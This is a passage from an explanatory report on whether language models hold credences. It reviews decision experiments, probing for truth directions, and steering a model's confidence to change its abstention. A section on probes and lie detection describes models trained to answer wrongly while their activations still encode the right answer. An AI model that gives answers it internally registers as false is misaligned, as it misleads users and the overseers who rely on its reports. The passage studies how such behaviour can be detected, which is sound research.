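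A threshold that looks misplaced might instead reflect a change in belief. Suppose a model's fitted threshold for the 2:1 bet is 0.5. The model might require 50 per cent confidence before it bets, or it might use the correct threshold of 1/3 but halve its odds on the event whenever a prompt mentions betting, which turns a probability of 0.5 into 1/3. Either would change only α, so the curve fits equally well in both cases.

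Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) separate the two in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* by asking for a new probability along with each decision. They gave six small models 200 cases from 20 datasets, with five pairs of costs and eight wordings that included insurance, betting and trading. Both kinds of error were common. When the models answered without reasoning, their probabilities differed by 0.16 to 0.24 from those they had given before seeing any payoffs, after an adjustment for random variation. Between a quarter and a half of their decisions also went against the probability stated in the same reply. Fine-tuning reduced both errors. When the fine-tuned models answered without reasoning, their probabilities were less stable on unfamiliar subjects, and their choices were worse in unfamiliar wordings. This suggests the two errors have different causes.

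For at least some small models, a shift in belief can't be the whole explanation. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Moon showed each model its own answer to a question, gave the probability that the answer was correct, and told the model to abstain if that probability was below a threshold. The average score was 0.037, on a measure where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold. In a separate test with ordinary questions and a threshold of 75 per cent, adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised the abstention rate from 20 to 91 per cent. With that line included, raising the threshold from 50 to 90 per cent made almost no difference. These models' decisions to abstain therefore tell us more about the prompt's wording than about the models'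 confidence.

Stronger models can have misplaced thresholds too. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) asked six models whether patients needed emergency care, in 1,248 variants of cases written by doctors. With high reasoning effort, the four models they highlight stated a higher probability for a randomly chosen emergency than for a randomly chosen non-emergency 88 to 94 per cent of the time. The researchers then told the models how serious a missed emergency was compared with a needless referral, at ratios from 1:100 to 100:1, and worked out from each model's decisions which ratio it had in effect used. GPT and DeepSeek models that reasoned first followed the instructions closely across most of the range. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 adjusted their decisions in the right direction but not far enough, especially at the extremes. GPT-5-mini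 with minimal reasoning and the DeepSeek models with none hardly adjusted theirs at all. Results were similar when the researchers stated the equivalent probability threshold instead of the ratio.

When a prompt doesn't specify any payoffs, the model has to set its own threshold, and small changes of wording can move it. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) asked seven models for recommendations on 240 decisions in medicine, finance and other fields. They described the same odds in different ways, such as "60% chance of success" and "40% chance of not succeeding", and the models could answer yes, no or uncertain. The change of wording altered the recommendation in 32.4 per cent of comparisons, nearly always to or from "uncertain", and turned a yes into a no or the reverse in only 0.63 per cent. We would expect this if the wording moved the models' thresholds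 slightly, though it might also have changed how likely success seemed. GPT-5's recommendation changed in 33 per cent of comparisons, so this framing effect isn't limited to small models.

### Different reasoning about the same case

Smolin and Wilder also tested whether separate instances of a model share a degree of belief. For 30 cases in each domain, they had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about how likely the event was, without asking for a number. They collected five pieces of reasoning for each case, then continued each piece five times with a request for a probability. That gave 25 probabilities per case, all from the same weights and the same evidence.

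Probabilities that followed the same reasoning were more alike than probabilities that followed different reasoning about the same case. Differences in reasoning accounted for about half of the variance within a case. For example, suppose the average probability varies between pieces of reasoning with a standard deviation of 0.1, and answers that follow the same reasoning also vary with a standard deviation of 0.1. The total variance is then 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02, and half of it comes from differences in reasoning.

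In a further experiment, they collected 20 pieces of reasoning per case and asked all 16 questions after each one. They then predicted a model's decisions from its probabilities, and vice versa. Predictions were generally better, and sometimes much better, when both sets of answers followed the same piece of reasoning, but answers that followed different reasoning about the same case were still useful.

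The weights and the description of the case settle much of what an instance will believe, but not all of it. When reasoning about a patient, one instance might dwell on his age and another on his normal blood pressure, and they could end up with different degrees of belief from the same information. Conditionalisation can't justify this difference, because the reasoning contains no new evidence. But a doctor who read the same file on two days might also reach different opinions, and we would still say that she had an opinion each time.

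These results also affect what z represents. In the main experiment, the 16 answers about a case came from 16 conversations, each with its own reasoning. If each conversation has its own credences, z is closer to an average of the credences the model tends to reach on that evidence, not the credence of any one conversation. The main experiment may therefore make the model look less coherent within a single conversation than it is.

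Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, count three things as the strongest candidates for having a mind: a virtual instance (roughly, the model running in one conversation), a persona within one conversation, and a persona across a model's conversations. Smolin and Wilder's branching experiments do not compare these candidates because they did not vary the persona. The experiments also used short conversations about one case. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, warn that a model's beliefs, as shown in its answers and actions, may change unnoticed as text builds up in its context window. Instances with long and different histories might therefore diverge more than those in the branching experiments.

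### From a good prediction to a credence

The inferred value z may not be a credence, because its scale comes from the stated probability. The Beta distribution makes z the average of what the model states. Suppose training has taught a model to halve its odds when stating a probability, so that it writes 0.33 when its credence is 0.5. Then z will also be 0.33. The concordance index can't detect this, because halving the odds doesn't change the order of the cases.

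This error can be seen in the thresholds. If the model acts on its real credence, it will accept the 2:1 bet once that credence reaches 1/3, when z is only 0.2. Every other threshold will also be too low by the same factor in odds, in all three wordings. GPT-5.6 Terra's thresholds do not follow this pattern, so the scale seems about right for that model. The weaker models' thresholds differ between wordings, so no single correction to the scale could make them right in all three.

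The questions also cover only part of what credences do, since they test the link to action in detail but reveal little about the links to evidence and chance. Each question is about a single yes-or-no fact and asks for a single decision. All 12 prompts with instructions recommend a probability threshold for acting of 33.3 per cent or less, so none requires a model to be nearly certain before it acts. Smolin and Wilder do not add evidence in stages to see whether z rises by the right amount, state a known chance, or ask about combinations of claims. They list tasks beyond single-shot decisions as future work.

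Another difficulty is that all 16 prompts contain the same description, so the answers have an obvious common cause. A calculator that worked out kidney risk from age, blood pressure and diabetes, then compared the result with the threshold the payoffs implied, would get a nearly perfect score. It would also pass in the other domains if someone gave it formulas for them. Few people would say the calculator was confident of anything. Language models do something harder, because they produce the estimate from ordinary prose and nobody has given them a formula for each domain, but the score doesn't measure that difference.

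A sceptic could also argue that the model has a shared routine for predicting what a sensible person would write. Given a patient's profile, the routine might predict that a careful doctor would write "40 per cent" and accept a 2:1 bet. The model's answers would then be consistent because the doctor's would be, and z would describe an imaginary doctor's confidence. The strength of this objection depends on how the routine works. If the model first estimates how likely the disease is and then uses that estimate for every question, the estimate meets much of Lewis's definition, even if the model is also imitating a doctor. If the model has instead learned separately how doctors state probabilities and how they bet, it is like the system with two copies of a medical table, and no single state produces the 16 answers.

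Psychologists studying intelligence have been criticised for a similar inference. According to The Ideas Letter's *Reify This*, Charles Spearman and Cyril Burt looked for one hidden variable behind all mental ability using factor analysis, which summarises many correlated measurements with a few numbers. Stephen Jay Gould objected that they had treated a statistical summary as a real thing, which he called reification. The objection partly applies to z. If 16 answers about a patient are correlated, one number will summarise them fairly well whatever produced them. But z, combined with decision theory, also predicted how strong models would respond to kinds of payoff that the observer had not used to fit the equation, which a summary of past scores need not do. That makes z more than a summary, though it doesn't establish that z corresponds to a state inside the model.

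### What the authors and interpretationists reply

Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could agree with all their results and still deny that language models have beliefs. They claim that belief is a useful abstraction for predicting what highly capable models do, and add that this behaviour may have different causes in models and in people. Two related works are similarly cautious. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) acknowledges that methods of this type describe only observable behaviour, not its causes. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) fits simple models to choices between two options, each described by four graded attributes. The fitted models also predict new choices well, but the paper claims only a weak form of "superficial belief" limited to the decision at hand.

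Wilder argues on his blog that a test for beliefs needs a standard of rationality as well as predictive success. Decision theory supplies that standard in the experiment. He thinks it is reasonable to describe language models as having beliefs, at least for tasks as simple as these.

Interpretationists can go further and say that a strong model that passes enough tests of this kind has degrees of belief, with no extra fact for the sceptic to deny. They can exclude the calculator because its formula predicts everything it does, so attributing beliefs to it adds nothing, whereas no comparably simple formula is available for a language model. They also have a reason not to wait for evidence from inside the network. Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that methods which match internal features to beliefs or desires are too fragile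 to settle such questions, and that research on interpreting models should start from behaviour.

The interpretationist's argument is strongest for models like GPT-5.6 Terra, whose answers fit both a single z and the payoffs in the prompt. Even for these models, the argument relies on attributing a desire as well as a belief. The prompts specify what each outcome is worth, and the prediction works because the model adopts those values. An interpretationist would therefore say that Terra wants to follow the user's instructions and is, for example, 40 per cent confident that the patient is ill. Gemma 3 4B's threshold changes with the wording, so it is much less clear which desires, and therefore which degree of belief, to attribute to it.

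On Lewis's definition, these predictions are good evidence that the model has a credence, but it still matters whether one state produces both the model's probabilities and its decisions.

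## Evidence from inside the model

A researcher can test whether one internal state produces both a model's stated probabilities and its decisions by changing the numbers inside the network. If she increases that state without changing the prompt and the model takes more risks, the state helps produce its decisions. If its stated probabilities also rise, the state helps produce both. She first has to find a state worth changing, and most early research on the subject was an attempt to find one.

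### Looking for truth in the activations

The numbers that a model's layers compute as it reads a text are its activations. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, and at each one every token has a list of 4,096 activations. A probe is a small classifier that receives one such list, without the text, and predicts something about the text, such as whether a sentence is true. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, use linear probes, the simplest kind:

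p = 1 / (1 + exp(−w·h))

Here h is the list of activations, minus the average list for the training sentences, and w is a list of weights that training adjusts until p is close to 1 for true sentences and close to 0 for false ones. For example, with two activations, if h is (2, −1) and w is (1, 0.5), then w·h is 1.5 and p is about 0.82. Researchers call w a truth direction because moving the activations in the direction of w raises p.

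Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, used small neural networks as probes. They collected 6,084 true and false statements about six subjects, including animals, cities and chemical elements. They trained each probe on five subjects and tested it on the sixth, to check that it had learned something more general than facts about particular subjects. The probes did well on the subjects they had not been trained on.

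That method needs someone to label the statements. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, avoided labels by using pairs of opposites, such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat". They trained a probe to give the two sentences numbers p⁺ and p⁻ that minimise

(1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is 0 when the two numbers add up to 1. The second prevents the probe from outputting 0.5 for everything. The resulting probes were often more than 80 per cent accurate, and slightly more accurate than the answers the models gave when asked whether a statement was true.

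In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt both methods on LLaMA 30b, which has 60 layers. Their labelled probes also did well on new subjects, so they tried negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of these were true, so guessing would score about 50 per cent. They then trained the probes further on data that included the affirmative versions of the test statements and some negated statements about a different subject. The table gives the percentage of statements each probe classified correctly.

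| Layer | Facts | Negated facts | Negated facts, extra training | Companies | Negated companies | Negated companies, extra training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 83 | 41 | 53 | 72 | 56 | 57 |
| Fourth from last | 82 | 37 | 57 | 77 | 46 | 63 |
| Eighth from last | 81 | 37 | 60 | 74 | 43 | 60 |

Without the extra training, five of the six results on negated statements were worse than guessing. The unlabelled probes met Burns and colleagues' conditions almost perfectly, but were only 50 to 57 per cent accurate. At two of the three layers, they had learned to detect negation. At the fourth layer from the end, for example, they gave affirmative sentences an average score of 0.99 and negated ones 0.01. Exactly one sentence in each pair contains "not", so a probe that detects negation meets the conditions as well as one that detects truth.

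### What later probes found

*Truth is Universal* (2024) attributes the failure on negations to two directions in the activations. One separates true sentences from false ones of every kind. The other also separates them, but its sign flips for negated sentences. A probe trained only on affirmative sentences learns a mixture of the two. If each direction contributes +1 or −1 to the probe's score, a true affirmative sentence scores 2 and a false one −2, but true and false negated sentences both score 0 because the contributions cancel.

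Poulis and colleagues found that the mixture changes from layer to layer. In layers 4 to 10 of Llama 3.1 8B, a probe trained on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" almost always ranked false negated sentences above true ones. By the middle layers it ranked them correctly. The choice of layer can't fully explain the earlier failures, because Levinstein and Herrmann used the last layers of their model. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) suggests that success depends more on the language model than on the probe, and LLaMA 30b is weak by current standards.

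Probes also fail in ways unrelated to negation. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) found that probes trained on one popular set of questions did badly on eight others, though Poulis and colleagues report that training on more than 40 varied datasets helped. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that probes trained on different tasks relied on almost entirely different activations. In *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* (2025), probes on two 8-billion-parameter models failed on slightly longer prompts where the lie came before the end. Adding a key phrase to the end of each prompt largely fixed this.

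In the models that Poulis and colleagues tested, truth was easiest to detect when the model only had to recall facts. When the model had to count cities or do arithmetic, signs of truth appeared in later layers, and the directions representing it were less stable. Asking the model to judge whether a sentence was correct also changed the direction. So there is good evidence that these models represent the truth of simple factual statements. There is much less evidence that they use one representation for every subject, which we might expect if they had a single system of credences.

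### From information to credence

Even a perfectly accurate probe might not be detecting a belief. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine a man who forecasts share prices very well by reversing the predictions of his uncle, who is always wrong. The forecasts rely entirely on information from the uncle, but they aren't the uncle's opinions, because he buys shares according to his own predictions. Similarly, a probe may compute an accurate number from activations that the model uses in some other way. Herrmann and Levinstein's later paper includes a "use" condition for this reason.

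The answer that can be read from a model's activations can differ from the answer it gives. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from “Quirky” Language Models* (2023) studied models trained to answer wrongly in certain contexts and found that researchers could still read the right answer from a model's activations while it gave the wrong one. This might be knowledge that the model withholds, or information left over from earlier training that no longer affects its answers. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) notes that when a model answers truthfully, the correct answer is also the one it is about to give, so a probe trained on those answers could be tracking either one. In contexts where models answered untruthfully, probes on middle layers usually gave the correct answer, but probes on later layers sometimes followed what the model was about to write.

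A probe's output need not be a degree of confidence, even if it is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose a model marks every statement as either true or false, and 80 per cent of those it marks true are true. A probe trained to be accurate will give each of them 0.8. That number measures how reliable the marks are, and the model has no intermediate degrees of confidence. The unlabelled method has the opposite fault, because its training pushes the probe towards certainty whatever the model's credences are. If the model's credences in two opposite statements were 0.6 and 0.4, a probe that reported them would have a penalty of 0.4² = 0.16. Reporting 0.99 and 0.01 would reduce the penalty to 0.0001.

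### Changing confidence and watching the choice

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* studies abstention by altering models' activations as well as reading them. The researchers, at Google DeepMind, turned 1,000 difficult factual questions, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, into multiple-choice questions with four options. They tested GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B. They also tried Llama 3.1 70B, but left it out of the analysis because it abstained on only 4 per cent of questions.

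In the first phase, the models had to pick one of the four answers. The researchers recorded the token probability of each model's choice and adjusted it with the softmax temperature that gave the best calibration on 1,000 other questions. For GPT-4o this temperature was 4.1, which would lower a probability of 0.997 to about 0.64 if the other three options had 0.001 each. The researchers also had each model rate its answer on the ten-phrase scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Neither measurement could reflect a decision about abstaining, because the models did not yet have that option.

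In the second phase, the researchers repeated the questions with a fifth option, to abstain. GPT-4o chose it 56.6 per cent of the time, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 63.7 to 69.1 per cent. Its confidence in the first phase predicted whether it would abstain, with an increase of 0.1 lowering the probability by about 12 percentage points. In standardised units, the effect of confidence was 0.99, about ten times the effect of the question's difficulty, its wording, or how easily a Wikipedia search found relevant text. But confidence alone accounted for only about 11 per cent of the variation in abstention, by their measure of fit. They estimate that the model was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of about 77 per cent, though the coefficients they report for confidence alone imply about 56 per cent.

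*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* reports the intervention only for Gemma, whose activations the researchers could alter. They took 25 questions on which Gemma's best answer was far more probable than abstaining, and 25 on which the two were close. Gemma had answered all 50 correctly, so the groups differed in confidence but not in accuracy. The researchers subtracted the second group's average activations from the first's to get a list of numbers called a steering vector. They then added or subtracted small multiples of this vector while Gemma processed 500 other questions. Without steering, Gemma abstained on about 28 per cent of them. It abstained on 66.5 per cent with the strongest steering towards low confidence, and on 7 per cent with the strongest steering towards high confidence.

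The vector might represent readiness to answer rather than confidence, since the researchers chose the 50 questions partly by how probable abstaining was. But the groups also differed in Gemma's confidence about which answer was right, which is some evidence against this interpretation. In the confident group, Gemma gave an average probability of 0.64 to its best answer and 0.12 to abstaining, which leaves 0.24 for the other three answers. In the other group, the figures were 0.29, 0.27 and 0.44. A cleaner experiment would build the vector from the first phase, when the prompt didn't mention abstaining.

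The researchers attribute 67 per cent of the vector's effect to a shift of probability from abstaining to the real answers, and 26 per cent to a change in how confident Gemma had to be before it answered. The 67 per cent is weaker evidence than it seems, because Gemma always gave the most probable option. Anything that made it abstain less often, even a bias against the number 5, which stood for abstaining, would have to shift probability in this way.

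In the last phase, the researchers told the models to abstain if their confidence was below a threshold, which they varied from 0 to 100 per cent. GPT-4o responded to both the threshold and its earlier confidence, with standardised effects of 1.03 and 1.09. But it was far too cautious. For a confidence of C per cent, the threshold at which it was equally likely to answer or abstain was roughly

1.80 × C − 97.6

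At a confidence of 80 per cent this is about 46 per cent, when it should be 80. Gemma barely responded to the instruction until the researchers tried 20 rewordings and chose the most effective. The results show that confidence can guide these models' choices, but not that it does so reliably whatever the instruction.

### Confidence in an answer and confidence in a proposition

Suppose Gemma correctly answers that Michael Sugeno received the award. The answer is right exactly if Sugeno received it, so Gemma's confidence in the answer should equal its confidence that Sugeno received the award. But a single steering vector raised Gemma's confidence on questions about hundreds of people and events. The vector probably changes a general signal that the chosen answer is right, whatever that answer is. A credence is about one particular proposition. If someone becomes more confident that Sugeno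 won, she should become less confident that Kazuo Tanaka did, and should refuse bets on Tanaka that she would have accepted before. Researchers could test for this by steering Gemma and then offering it such bets.

The same experiment could test whether the vector affects anything besides abstention. The phrases models chose to describe their confidence helped predict abstention even after the researchers controlled for token probability. The two measures were only weakly related, with correlations of about 0.3 to 0.4. Linear probes on Gemma's activations just before its answer explained 58 per cent of the variation in adjusted token probability and 39 per cent of the variation in the phrases. The researchers infer that Gemma has an internal state with at least two parts, and that each measure captures only some of it. Smolin and Wilder, by contrast, gained nothing by adding a second hidden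 number. Their questions were about patients and games, not a model's own answers, so both results could be right. If the DeepMind researchers are right about Gemma, its decision to answer depends on more than one degree of confidence.

The researchers also never gave a model new information for or against an answer, so they could not see whether the internal state responds to evidence. In a 2025 study by Schouten and others, which Poulis and colleagues cite, adding a premise before a statement could change a probe's output for that statement, but the probe was reading a different state in a different kind of task. Lewis's definition requires a single state that both responds to evidence and guides choices, and separate findings about two states don't show that either one does both.

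A combined test would add a reliable document about the award to the prompt. If the document supports Sugeno, Gemma's activations should move in the direction of high confidence, and the model should abstain less. Researchers could then reverse the change in activations while leaving the document in place. If Gemma went back to abstaining, they would have good reason to think the evidence had affected its choice by changing those activations.

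### Choices that don't persist

A credence usually lasts for a while, so it also matters whether a model's internal states persist through a conversation. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* with a form of Twenty Questions. They gave the model a list of ten numbers or ten named things and told it to pick one secretly. A second model then asked yes-or-no questions. After each reply, the researchers copied the conversation and asked in the copy which item the model had picked.

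GPT-4o changed its target after 43 per cent of turns in games with numbers and 23 per cent in games with named things, and at least once in every game. It never contradicted itself openly, because each new target fitted the replies it had already given. For example, if the list includes 12, 37 and 81 and it has answered that its number is odd, it can name 37 now and 81 later. DeepSeek V3.1 changed its target in about 38 per cent of turns in both versions, and contradicted itself in 81 per cent of games with numbers. The researchers set the temperature to 0 where they could, so random sampling doesn't explain GPT-4o's changes. Writing the chosen target into the conversation kept it stable.

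Luo and colleagues describe this as drift in the model's internal beliefs, but they never examined activations. Their evidence for an internal state is the model's answers in the copy. A simpler interpretation is that the model never picked a target. It could answer each question with whatever fits the conversation so far and invent a target when asked for one, as a person playing the game could.

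Unlike a credence, a secret choice also has to be stored, because nothing in the text favours 37 over 81. If the text reports a positive test for an infection, a model can reach the same degree of confidence every time it reads the conversation, without storing anything in between. The study is therefore evidence that models are bad at keeping arbitrary commitments they haven't written down. It would be evidence of unstable credences only if the models' probabilities also changed while the evidence stayed the same.

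### Does credence require a particular internal state?

All this research assumes that what goes on inside a model matters. Some philosophers deny this, and the best-known argument against them uses an imaginary machine from Ned Block's 1981 paper "Psychologism and Behaviorism". The machine stores every sensible conversation of up to an hour. When someone types a message, it finds a stored conversation that begins with the exchange so far and prints the next line. It could talk like an intelligent person about anything, but Block argued that all the intelligence it showed would be its programmers'.

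If the programmers wrote every line as a careful doctor would, the machine would respond to a report of a positive test as a doctor might. It would give a 50 per cent chance of infection and accept a bet on it at 2 to 1. It would pass every behavioural test in this report. Yet the percentage and the bet are separate entries, and changing one would not change the other.

A functionalist could reply that the machine's place in the table is a state, since it changes when evidence arrives and determines what the machine does next. But two conversations that give the same evidence in a different order lead to different places, which have nothing in common except what the programmers wrote after them. Someone could still call all the places followed by "50 per cent" a single state. Functionalists would have to disagree about whether such a collection can fill the role of a credence, or whether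 only a state with some unity of its own can.

On a view like Schwitzgebel's, the design of Block's machine doesn't prevent it from having beliefs. If the machine would keep answering and betting like the doctor in every situation, the best way to predict it is to treat it as confident. Interpretationists have a particular reason to take this position, because Block's machine, unlike the kidney-risk calculator, follows no simple formula. The only complete description of it, other than the doctor's beliefs and desires, is the table itself, which is too long for anyone to use. Interpretationists must either accept that the machine has credences or add a requirement about what is inside it.

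A more modest reply is that nobody could build Block's table. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ sequences of ten tokens. Only a small fraction would make sense, but an hour's conversation has thousands of tokens, so the table would still be far too large. Any real system that handles so many conversations has to use the same internal steps for many of them, so success on enough new cases is evidence about its internal states as well as its behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein similarly reject the claim that memorisation and shallow shortcuts fully explain what language models do. The steering experiment supports their view for one kind of choice, whether to abstain. Editing a line of the table would change a single reply, whereas a vector made from 50 questions changed how often Gemma abstained on 500 others.
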